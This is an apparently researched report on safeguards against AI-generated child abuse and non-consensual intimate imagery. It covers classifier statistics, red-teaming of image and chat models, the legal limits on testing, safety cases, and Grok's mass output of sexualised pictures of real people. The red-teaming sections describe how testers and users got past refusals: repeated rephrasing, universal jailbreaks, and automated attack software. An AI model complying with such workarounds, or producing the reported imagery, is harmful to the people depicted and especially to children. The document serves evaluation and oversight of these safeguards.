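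ROOST notes that OpenAI's model card explains why precision can differ greatly between a test set and a live service. The main reason is that illegal images are very rare on the service, as in the earlier example with 10 million outputs a day.

Hash matching makes abusive images even rarer among the uploads that a classifier checks. Suppose a service receives a million uploads, of which 100 are abusive, and its classifier has a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the classifier checks everything, it flags 85 abusive images and about 1,000 lawful ones, so its precision is 8%. Suppose instead that hash matching first removes 80 abusive images that are already on a list. The classifier catches 17 of the remaining 20 and still flags about 1,000 lawful images, so its precision drops below 2%. The service now catches 97 of the 100 abusive images, up from 85, even though the lower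 precision makes its classifier look much worse.

The false positive rate can also change, because it depends on which lawful images the classifier is run on. Landscapes are easy to tell apart from CSAM, but family beach photos, medical pictures and adult pornography are harder. A paediatric clinic and a landscape generator would therefore get different false positive rates from the same software, and each would need to measure precision on its own images before choosing a threshold.

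OpenAI says a score alone can't establish that an image is abusive, so people with expertise need to review it. They can't do so before a user sees a generated picture, so a provider could set a fairly low score threshold for withholding the picture and a higher one for sending the case to a reviewer, who would decide whether to report it.

Cost is less of an obstacle than it was, because the classifier is free for organisations that OpenAI approves and Coop is free too. ROOST says applicants need a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, which could still be hard for one person with a small app. But if the EU measures adequacy against the state of the art, a provider that qualifies for a free classifier and uses none will struggle to argue that it couldn't afford one.

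### Live voice

Voice models leave much less time for checks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* presents a model that can listen and speak at the same time, so it can say "mhmm" while the user is still talking. According to the model's system card, OpenAI checks what the model says during the conversation. If the system detects potentially unsafe speech, it can redirect the response, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or offer sources of help in text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation.

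People speak about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second. If the system needs one second to recognise a prohibited phrase and cut the sound, the user hears two or three more words. If it needs four seconds, the user hears ten more, which is enough for a short instruction.

An ordinary text-to-speech tool can avoid a delay from checking by producing sound faster than it plays it. If the tool is five seconds ahead, a two-second check finishes before the user hears the checked audio. A model that listens while it speaks can't work so far ahead, because its next words depend on what the user is saying now. Making the conversation more natural therefore leaves less finished speech to check before it is played.

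As with streamed text, false alarms add up over repeated checks. A classifier that checks a ten-minute call every two seconds makes 300 decisions. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per decision and independent errors, 26% of harmless calls would have at least one false alarm. This is a good reason to respond gradually, since a user may not notice that the model has changed course but would certainly notice if the call ended.

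Using two models can also save time. In its report on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI says it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its slower reasoning model should assess. The reasoning model sometimes runs *asynchronously*, meaning that the user's session continues during the check and the system can still intervene later. This avoids delaying the conversation, but content may appear before it has been checked.

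The simplest way to check speech is to transcribe it and run a text classifier on the transcript, but a transcript leaves out how the voice sounds. "I agreed to the transfer" is harmless in a stock voice but could be part of a fraud in the voice of a company's finance director. A safeguard against impersonation therefore has to analyse the sound.

OpenAI built new evaluations for GPT-Live that focus on how people use voice differently from text, based partly on real use of its earlier voice mode. This is a better approach than reading old text prompts aloud. The most useful measurements for a regulator would be how long the audio takes to stop after the first unlawful word and what share of lawful calls the system interrupts.

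Since 31 July 2026, supported GPT-Live audio has also carried an inaudible watermark, which OpenAI's public verification tool can detect. The watermark may help an investigator trace a recording to the model that made it, but it doesn't prevent illegal content from being generated.

### Video and interactive worlds

A service that makes short clips can check them much as an image service checks pictures. According to *Our Approach to Child Safety* by Runway, which makes a video generator, the company compares everything users upload with lists of known CSAM and runs a classifier to find new material. Other classifiers look for attempts to create CSAM. Runway's staff review everything flagged, and the company sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025. We can't calculate a success rate from that number because it includes only the cases Runway confirmed, and the number its classifiers missed is unknown.

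A finished ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, and checking all of them costs 240 times as much as checking one. A service can save money by checking a sample, but it may then miss a prohibited image that appears only briefly. If it checks one frame a second and the image is visible for a quarter of a second, there is a 25% chance that a checked frame contains the image. If the classifier's recall on a single frame is 85%, the chance of catching the image is about 21%.

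Most prohibited scenes last longer than that, and checking a scene several times gives the classifier more chances to detect it. The extra checks help less than they might seem to, because neighbouring frames are so similar. A classifier that misses an image of a particular child in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

In an interactive world, the user watches while the checks run. ABot-World-0 generates 16 frames per second. If a safeguard checked one frame each second and took 0.3 seconds to decide, an unlawful scene could stay on screen for up to 1.3 seconds, or about 20 frames, even if the safeguard never made a mistake. Anyone recording the screen could keep those frames.

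The provider could instead hold back each segment until the check is complete, which would add 0.3 seconds to the system's existing delay of 1.2 seconds. Players might accept the extra wait in a slow exploration game, but a racing game would become unpleasant to play.

Each segment feeds into the next, so if the software removes an unlawful frame from the screen but leaves it in the model's memory, the next segment may continue the same scene. The software would have to return to the last acceptable segment and generate again from there, preferably with a different instruction.

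A classifier's results on still images may not hold for video. According to ROOST, OpenAI's CSAM classifier hadn't been tested on video when it was released. Video frames may be blurred, and a frame that is ambiguous on its own can be clear from the movement before and after it. A provider that checks video one frame at a time should therefore test its classifier on video made by its own model.

### Age, identity and consent

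Even a perfect image classifier would not have all the facts that decide whether a picture is illegal. Of these facts, age is the easiest to see, at least in young children, but near 18 it becomes guesswork. Suppose software estimates age with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of three years. With a cutoff of 18, it would misclassify a quarter of 16-year-olds as adults and a quarter of 20-year-olds as children. If the provider blocked sexual images of anyone with an estimated age under 25, the software would pass only about one in 700 images of 16-year-olds, but it would also block 84% of those of 22-year-olds.

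An invented person has no date of birth, so under the law in England and Wales, a computer-made image that looks like a photograph is treated as showing a child if that is the "predominant impression" it gives. A classifier that judges appearance is at least assessing what this test depends on. In a genuine photograph of a real person, appearance is only evidence of age. A 17-year-old who looks 25 is still a child, and more training on pictures won't enable a classifier to tell that from appearance.

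Identity is harder to detect because a face doesn't come with a name. A provider could compare each generated face with a collection of photographs of real people. If the collection has 10 million faces and the software wrongly matches one pair in a million, an invented face would get ten false matches on average. The search would also miss a private person whose photo isn't in the collection, even though classmates or colleagues might recognise them at once. The request is often a better clue than the picture, particularly if it contains a name or comes with a photograph. Even an uploaded photograph isn't conclusive, since the person in it may be AI-generated, as in Mantzarlis's test of nudifier sites.

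An image doesn't show whether the person in it consented to an edit. Someone may have agreed to pose for a nude photograph but not to an AI edit of it, or to one edit but not the next. A provider could ask the user for a live selfie and compare it with the uploaded photo, which would be much better evidence than a ticked box. But the provider would have to collect sensitive biometric data, and the check would work only for people editing pictures of themselves. If a user uploads a photo of a partner, the provider would need to contact the partner separately and make sure the user isn't replying from a second phone.

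## Attack tests and the legal limits on them

Users may adapt to a safeguard, for example by faking a partner's consent from a second phone. Red-teaming can show how well the safeguard withstands this, because testers see what the system blocked and change their next attempt.

In a case from June 2026, Mindgard, a British company that specialises in getting around AI safeguards, induced ChatGPT to produce violent and sexualised pictures. OpenAI added safeguards against that type of request, but the testers then found other ways to get such pictures, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). If OpenAI had only rerun the original requests, the problem might have looked solved. The pictures broke OpenAI's rules but were not necessarily illegal.

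### Who runs the attacks and what they measure

A company's own team can test a product before release, see the score a classifier gave each request, and switch off one safeguard to find out how well the next one works. But the team may overlook what a stranger would try, and its employer wants to release the product. Paid outside testers bring different ideas, although their contract may limit what they can try or publish.

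Some companies also offer public bounties, which pay anyone who gets past the safeguards. Bounties attract more people with more varied methods, but the company hears only about the successes that people submit, and someone who finds a working method may prefer to keep it to themselves.

Government institutes can test several companies' systems in the same way, which makes the results easier to compare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 models since 2023. It shared its results mostly with government and the companies until it published its first trends report in December 2025.

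Testers usually report either the share of attempts that produce prohibited output or the number of hours or attempts needed for a first success. Software can measure the success rate by sending thousands of requests, but the effort needed for a first success is more informative when successes are very rare. Neither figure means much without a description of the testers, since an expert may need an hour to do something that most users would never manage.

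### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes a system in which one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as it streams. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets around a model's safeguards for many different requests. They sought weapons information, which Anthropic prohibits but which isn't necessarily illegal to write down. None found a method that made the model answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

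Those testers attacked an early version of the system. A later version was practical to run. It raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed by 23.7%. Anthropic checked this version with automated attacks, so the testers' 3,000 hours are only indirect evidence about it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presents a successor that needs less computing. Small classifiers screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to larger ones. Suppose a large classifier needs 100 times as much computing per check as a small one, and the small one passes on 1% of exchanges. Screening then takes 2% of the computing it would take if the large classifier checked everything. With this and other changes, the new system needed a fortieth of the computing of Anthropic's own baseline, and it refused 0.05%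 of production traffic.

On the hypothetical service with 10 million outputs a day, the 2025 system would refuse about 38,000 extra requests a day, and the 2026 system about 5,000. Some of those refusals would be correct, so the number of wrong refusals would be lower.

Testers attacked the 2026 system for more than 1,700 hours. No attack got it to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. If every hour were an independent attempt, the testers could be 95% confident that such attacks succeed less than once in about 570 hours. But the hours aren't independent, because testers learn as they work.

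Counting an attack as successful only if it works on all eight questions makes sense for weapons information, because someone who wants to build a weapon needs many pieces of it. The same criterion would be far too lenient for CSAM, because a single image is enough to break the law, and an attack that worked on seven of the eight questions wouldn't count.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

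AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that they are becoming harder to find, at least in some areas. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological weapons and similar misuse in the newer system. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase as from minutes to several hours.

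Several hours is still not long for a determined attacker, and if that person publishes the method, others can copy it in minutes until the company blocks it. Software may also reduce the effort. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The 40-fold increase is weak evidence about safeguards against illegal images. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI found that the strength of safeguards varies hugely with the company, the type of request and whether anyone can download the model. AISI also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate the real risk, because the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. That caveat does not apply to CSAM, because the image itself is illegal.

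### A success rate for image generators

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against commercial image generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Their software wrote the prompts and learned from the results. Up to 13% of its prompts produced an image that people confirmed as a clear violation. The main category was nude pictures of adult women. The companies prohibit these pictures, but they are lawful in most countries if the woman is invented.

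The software requested three images for each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one of them broke the rules. A 13% success rate per prompt therefore means that between 4.3% and 13% of the images were prohibited, depending on whether each successful prompt produced one prohibited image or three. The software could also make 2,500 image requests in a single search for approaches that worked, so the result applies to a persistent attacker, not to someone typing a first request.

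Much of the study is about how to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Kharlapenko and colleagues had people label about 1,300 images and compared the labels with the results of automated judges used in earlier research. One popular nudity detector found only 5% to 24% of the images that people considered explicit, depending on the generator. Another judge found at least 79% of them, but roughly two-thirds or more of its flags were wrong.

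These errors can reverse the conclusion. An earlier attack method succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts according to its own judge, but on only five under the stricter criteria. Another method's success rate fell from 100% to zero. A company could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If it tested its safeguards with a detector that finds 5% of violations, it would report about one-twentieth of the true failure rate.

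Even the human labels were uncertain. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the labellers was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and 0.24 to 0.38 for categories such as hate and graphic violence. The labellers were also members of the research team. A regulator using such a test would need a written definition of success and, preferably, labellers with no stake in the result.

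The results of an attack test also depend on the filter's settings. On a system that the researchers controlled, one attack method produced prohibited output in 13% of images with a loose filter threshold. When they tightened the threshold and changed nothing else, the method never succeeded. A company that reports an attack test should therefore record the exact model and threshold, because a small change to either can make the result obsolete.

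### Why a low success rate can still mean near-certain success

The chance of at least one successful attack grows with repeated attempts, just as the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated checks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

**Hypothetical example: chance of at least one prohibited output**

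| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 75% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If a safeguard stops 97% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of getting past it at least once. At one attempt a minute, that takes less than two hours. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is the same if 100 people make one attempt each.

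Attempts by the same person are rarely independent, though. Suppose the average is 3% because 3% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. Someone who repeats one randomly chosen request 100 times still has only a 3% chance of success, while someone who tries 100 different requests has about a 95% chance. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may succeed more often.

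The provider can make later attempts harder by suspending accounts. If it suspends an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker with a 3% success rate per request has about a 26% chance of succeeding before losing the account. Having to open a new account slows the attacker slightly, and only if the service checks a phone number or a payment card. A test of the filter alone doesn't measure this protection, so testers should also measure how many attempts a new account can make before the provider stops it.

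### When a successful test is a crime

These methods pose a serious problem for testing CSAM safeguards, because a successful attack produces CSAM. Showing a low failure rate takes thousands of attempts, and the tester can't be sure that the safeguards will block them all. In some countries, even a blocked request may be an attempted offence.

According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies that want to test whether a model can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". As a result, they can't find out when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix worked. This is a problem for a provider in the EU, which may have to show that its safeguards are adequate.

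The EU leaves the solution to its member states. Under Recital 13 of its regulation, the ban on CSAM systems should not prevent their use where a "without right" defence applies under national law. It mentions police work and the "legitimate use" of a system for red-teaming. The term "without right" comes from a 2011 directive that requires member states to punish CSAM offences committed without right, which implies that some people may have a right to handle such material.

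A company's lawyers might still hesitate because the recital concerns only the AI Act's own ban. A tester also needs a defence under the criminal law of each country involved, so a company with testers in Ireland and Germany would have to check both. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether private red-teaming counts by itself or needs a specific power in national law. The recital covers tests "for the purpose of assessing the system's compliance", which may not include an academic's comparison of several generators for a paper.

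The UK plans to authorise testers in advance. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister make regulations that create defences for authorised people who test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The authorisation can carry conditions and fees, and the regulations can make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Section 112 lists the offences that a defence can cover. Most concern sexual or obscene material, including intimate images of adults made without consent, and none is a terrorism offence.

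The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect a tester until the minister has made regulations, which Parliament must approve, and has authorised that tester. Technology companies and child safety charities are among the intended testers, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The two sections allow testing but don't require it, so a company need not apply for authorisation.

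In the United States, testers lack a clear federal defence. Federal law covers computer-generated sexual images of minors even if no real child exists, provided the images are legally obscene, according to *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* by the law firm Traverse Legal. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to create a safe harbour for companies that red-team their models for CSAM. It also reports that Arkansas has an exception for testing, which gives no protection from federal law. The Senate has passed a bill, *S. 3023*, that would limit liability for storing CSAM on behalf of law enforcement, but storing evidence is different from testing a model.

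Pfefferkorn compares this testing with computer security research, where the Justice Department moved to protect good-faith researchers in 2022. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a security researcher can usually demonstrate a weakness without making anything illegal to possess, while a successful CSAM test leaves an illegal file that someone has to secure and destroy. The UK's approach handles this better than a general good-faith defence would, because the government can set storage rules before testing starts and an offender can't claim after an arrest to have been testing. But a small game studio may not have the time or money to get authorisation.

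Legal protection may also do little to make unwilling companies test. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post, agrees with Pfefferkorn about the law but doubts that xAI has much interest in making Grok safer. With a safe harbour, such a company could at least no longer use the excuse that testing is illegal. To make it test, lawmakers would have to add a duty, such as the EU's requirement that safeguards be shown to work.

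### Tests that avoid making illegal material

Until they have legal protection, companies can use substitutes. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* advises testers to imitate real offenders, including in several languages, while staying within the law, but testers can't fully do both when testing for CSAM.

Testers can instead use similar but lawful content. If a service prohibits all sexual images, they can measure how often it produces nude pictures of invented adults, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did. A high failure rate would also be a warning about CSAM, since some of the same safeguards have to stop both. A low failure rate would be less reassuring, because the model or the filter may behave differently when the request involves a child. The method does not help with services that allow adult content.

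Testers can also disconnect the image generator and send prompts only to the filter that checks them. This produces no images, so they can try far more wordings, although they still need legal advice about the prompts themselves. They learn which prompts the filter lets through, but not whether the generator would have produced an illegal image, produced a harmless one or refused.

The classifier that checks finished images needs a separate test on existing material held by an organisation permitted to keep it. OpenAI ran such a test with NCMEC. This material may not resemble what a particular new model would generate.

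Testing each part of a system separately leaves the combined failure rate unknown. If the prompt filter lets through 2% of prohibited requests, the generator always complies and the image classifier misses 10% of prohibited images, the combined rate is 0.2% if the misses are unrelated. It could be as high as 2% if the same requests defeat both checks. Only a test of the whole system could show which figure is closer.

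Safeguards against non-consensual intimate material are easier to test, because consent can make the picture lawful. Testers could use photos donated by adult volunteers, as Mantzarlis suggested for nudifier sites. The service would have no record of the volunteers' consent, so its safeguards should respond as they would to a photo of a stranger. The result might not apply to celebrities, whose faces or names some filters may recognise. The volunteers would need strong assurances about who sees the pictures and when the testers delete them.

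### Combining the results in a safety case

A provider with all these partial results still has to explain why they show its system is safe enough. It can do this in a *safety case*, a format borrowed from industries such as defence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which begins "A structured argument, supported by a body of evidence".

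The paper distinguishes an inability case, in which the developer argues that the model can't do the harmful thing, from a control case, in which the developer accepts that the model can do it and argues that the safeguards contain that ability. An inability case is easy to make for a text-only chatbot accused of generating images. It is much harder for an image generator, because the developer may need to try to generate illegal output to show that the model can't produce it. Most image services would therefore need a control case.

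*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer can build a control case by breaking a broad claim into smaller, testable ones. Its broad claim is that a model with safeguards doesn't raise the risk of a hypothetical large-scale harm above a set threshold. Red-team results help support this claim, but the argument also depends on how quickly the developer could respond if the risk rose. The example assumes one month, which the paper describes as an arbitrary stand-in.

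A provider could adapt this to an image service. Suppose its broad claim is that attackers get past the safeguards no more than ten times a month. It estimates from its logs that 500 people a month try, for an average of two hours each, or 1,000 hours in total. If red-teamers needed 40 hours for each success, the provider should expect about 25 successes a month, so the claim fails. The provider would have to improve the safeguards until a success took at least 100 hours, or reduce the number of attempts, for instance by suspending accounts sooner.

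A regulator can check each step of such an argument by asking for the red-teamers' records, comparing their skills with those of real attackers, and examining how the provider estimated the 500. That estimate may be the weakest part, because the logs include only the attackers the provider noticed. The calculation is also valid only if attackers work separately. If one of them posts a working method online, the other 499 may need only a few minutes each, so the provider has to show how quickly it can detect and block a shared method.

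The threshold would be controversial for CSAM, because few regulators would want to approve a document that allows ten illegal images a month. But a provider can't honestly claim zero, and the EU's preamble may only require providers to reduce the likelihood of such output sufficiently. A written threshold at least shows what the provider means by "sufficiently", and the regulator can reject it if it is too high.

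## What audits and incidents show about live products

A safety case depends largely on the provider's own records, but once a product is live, outsiders can also observe its public output. The best-documented example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In the winter of 2025–26, it posted so many sexualised pictures of real people on X, Musk's social network, that regulators in several countries opened investigations.

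### Eleven days on X

Grok became part of X in December 2024, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). Subscribers could tag @grok in a post and ask it to edit a picture, and Grok posted the result publicly in reply. A year later, X opened image generation to all its users. The Independent reported that on 29 December 2025 users also got a feature for altering real photos. They could use it to show people undressed, in bikinis or in sexual positions.

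Most image tools show the picture privately to the user, who then decides whether to share it. Grok created and published the image in one step, so the person in the photo could find the altered version beneath their own post. This made the harm worse, but also made Grok's failures unusually easy to count.

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 (8 January, according to KQED), and on 14 January it added technical barriers against edits that undress people. X and xAI also blocked the feature where such edits are illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

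The first restriction probably reduced the number of pictures, and a payment card makes a user easier to trace. But it did not help Grok recognise prohibited requests, and anyone willing to pay could still make them. The second restriction also left a gap, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the standalone Grok app was still undressing real people after 14 January.

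### Estimating the number of pictures

The most widely cited estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and labelled them with the help of AI. It found that 12,995 were sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children (results reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

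If a random sample of *n* pictures contains *k* of a certain kind, the best estimate of the total number of that kind among all *N* pictures is *Nk*/*n*. For Grok, that gives about 3.0 million sexualised pictures, of which about 23,300 showed children.

Three other analyses used different methods. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed everything @grok posted over 24 hours (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour*, 2026). The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to classify those pictures as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined pictures from the last week of December.

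| | Pictures analysed | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised pictures of anyone | 65%, or about 11,400 an hour |
| The New York Times | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41%, or about 8,300 an hour |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying pictures | About 6,700 an hour |
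| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | Pictures of people in minimal attire | 53% |

The first two hourly rates are averages, calculated from totals of 3.0 million over 11 days and 1.8 million over nine days. The groups counted different things on different days, but all three rates are within a factor of two of each other, so the rough scale isn't in serious doubt.

The estimate for pictures of children is proportionally much less certain. The 3.0 million figure has a 95% margin of sampling error of only about 30,000 either way. But a count of 101 has a standard error of about √101, or 10, so the plausible range is roughly 81 to 121 pictures in the sample, or 19,000 to 28,000 in total.

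Labelling errors add to this. If the labelling process has a recall of *r* and a false positive rate of *f*, and the true share of such pictures is *p*, then the share it labels is *q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Rearranged, this gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

CCDH's *q* for children was 0.505%. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the corrected estimate would be about 20,800 pictures. Raising the false positive rate to 0.3% would reduce it to about 10,600. With no false positives and a recall of 80%, it would be about 29,200. A false positive rate of 0.3% hardly matters when 65% of pictures are sexualised, but it can halve the estimate for something this rare.

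Bouchaud also found that Google's Gemini model judged 2% of the pictures to show people who looked 18 or younger, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The 2% can't be compared with CCDH's 0.5%, because it includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and pictures that may not be sexual.

None of the four groups counted illegal pictures. CCDH counted people in swimwear as "sexualised" and didn't assess whether they had consented to the edits. Some users may have asked Grok to edit photos of themselves. The pictures of children come closest to a legal category, but a picture of a child in swimwear isn't necessarily CSAM. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) therefore overstates the finding when it refers to "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, because the figure is the middle of a range and covers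 a broader category than CSAM. AI Forensics also found Nazi and ISIS material, which it calls illegal. Much Nazi imagery is illegal in Germany, but most of it is lawful in the United States.

The estimates also do not measure how often Grok refused. Fulfilling three-quarters of 4 million requests for sexualised pictures would produce the same total as fulfilling a tenth of 30 million. Only xAI has the records needed to calculate the refusal rate. The samples also could not include pictures that users made privately in the standalone app.

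Sampling worked on X because sexualised pictures were common. On the hypothetical service where 1 output in 100,000 is illegal, a random sample of 20,000 outputs would have an 82% chance of containing no illegal ones.

### Testing Grok again

In the second half of January, nine Reuters reporters checked whether that month's restrictions worked by making the same kind of request again. They uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and told Grok, falsely, that the person in the photo hadn't consented. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had also told it that the person was particularly vulnerable. In a second round about two weeks later, it complied with 29 of 43 prompts. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) was still citing the findings in October.

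The fall from 82% to 67% may mean that xAI improved the safeguards in between, or it may be due to chance. A difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Both rates are far too high for a safeguard meant to prevent such pictures.

The reporters had in fact consented, so they could run the test without creating non-consensual material. A filter can't detect consent from a picture, but the reporters stated in the prompt that there was none, so the usual defence that the system had no way of knowing doesn't apply to Grok here.

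Reuters also tried the same or nearly the same prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. This matters for the EU's standard of adequacy because it suggests that effective protection against plainly worded requests was already available in January 2026. The refusals are weaker evidence about determined users. A system that refuses 55 prompts out of 55 could still fail on up to 5% of similar ones. The refusals are therefore compatible with OpenAI's own tests of its later image models, in which 1% to 2% of prompts produced a policy-breaking picture, and with the successful attacks by Kharlapenko and colleagues.

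### xAI's case against a user

In early January, Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it. xAI took this position to court in August, when it sued a South Carolina man it accuses of using Grok to make CSAM. The suit appears to be the first by an AI company against a user over what the company's own system produced, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026).

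xAI alleges that the man opened several accounts under false identities and wrote misleading prompts to turn non-sexual photographs into sexually explicit ones. By its account, Grok refused, and he kept altering the prompts to get around the refusals. He also faces criminal charges and hadn't publicly responded to the civil suit when The Next Web reported on it.

If the allegations are true, they support xAI's claim that the man acted deliberately. They would also mean that someone could get past Grok's safeguards by rephrasing a request until something worked. Musk wrote in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, but his own company later alleged that Grok had made some. The provider may have done too little even if the user is guilty. The EU's new rules, for example, also cover foreseeable ways around the safeguards.

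The complaint also includes xAI's statement that it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to NCMEC, which led to nearly 250 arrests in 2026. These figures show that xAI detects and reports a good deal of suspected abuse, but they can't give a failure rate because the summary doesn't separate requests that Grok refused from pictures it produced.

### What the regulators have found so far

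Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The case concerns X's duties as a social network, such as assessing the risk of illegal content and removing such content quickly. Ofcom could not investigate most of the pictures that users made in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act has a gap in its coverage of chatbots. In February, Ofcom was still considering a narrower investigation of xAI over age checks for pornography.

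Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) describes plans for its researchers to test X, and Grok on X, in February and March from accounts that Ofcom controlled. These tests could show how the product behaved after the January restrictions, but not what safeguards it had in December. To find that out, Ofcom needs X's internal records, which it has been demanding through legally binding information requests. This power gives it a large advantage over CCDH and Reuters, which could see only Grok's outputs.

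On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had found that unverified accounts could access some age-restricted pornography, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it immediately. Ofcom has made no finding on whether X broke the law. Before finding that X did, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond.

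The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, may be able to examine what Ofcom can't, because making a nude picture from someone's photo involves processing personal data, whether or not anyone shares the result. The Office opened its own investigation of X and xAI on 3 February, which covers whether they had appropriate safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

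The European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. The investigation also covers X's use of Grok to choose which posts to recommend, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026). The case was still pending on 3 December. The Commission can't use the new EU ban against the January pictures, because the ban began to apply eleven months later.

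The Act requires very large platforms to assess their own risks every year, and also before they add features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. In one of them, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but rated its dissemination as a "low risk item". This is the clearest conflict between what a company declared and what outsiders observed. Vergnolle argues from the companies' legal and technical links that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X had to assess it either way. X may argue that Grok is a separate product and didn't belong in the reports. The Commission hasn't yet ruled on this.

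Vergnolle also cites internal documents reported by the Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If so, having so few people to deal with tens of millions of users would help explain why the restrictions took so long.

### The lawsuits

In the proposed class action Doe v. xAI, four people are suing xAI in a federal court in San José, California. Three say that Grok publicly posted altered pictures of them on X in the first days of January. One of these, a woman who posted a fully clothed photo on 2 January, says she found Grok's version the next day. The fourth plaintiff alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise photos of her as a child. She learned of it after his arrest, and the pictures never appeared on X, so none of the four estimates could have counted them.

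xAI asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas, where X's terms of service tell users to sue. In September, the judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Another woman's suit over nude pictures is going the other way. In July, a judge in New York declined to halt its transfer to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). These rulings are about where and when the cases proceed, and say nothing about whether Grok's safeguards were adequate.

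Three teenagers from Tennessee filed a separate class action in March. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), allege that xAI knowingly profited from a tool that turned real photographs of the teenagers into CSAM, and that it refused to adopt standard measures to prevent this. They also accuse xAI of licensing the technology to third-party apps. These allegations are unproven.

Miller (2026) points out in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the teenagers' case could test Section 230, a US law written to protect online platforms from liability for what their users post. A court would have to decide whether a picture counts as content from the user who requested it or from the company whose model generated it. If it is the company's, Section 230 may offer little protection, and evidence about the quality of the safeguards would become much more important.

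### Darth Vader in Fortnite

A much smaller incident shows how quickly a company can respond when a failure is public and easy to describe. On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added an AI-voiced Darth Vader to its game Fortnite. Players could recruit him and talk to him through their microphones. Google's Gemini generated his replies, and ElevenLabs software turned them into speech in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones, with his family's consent.

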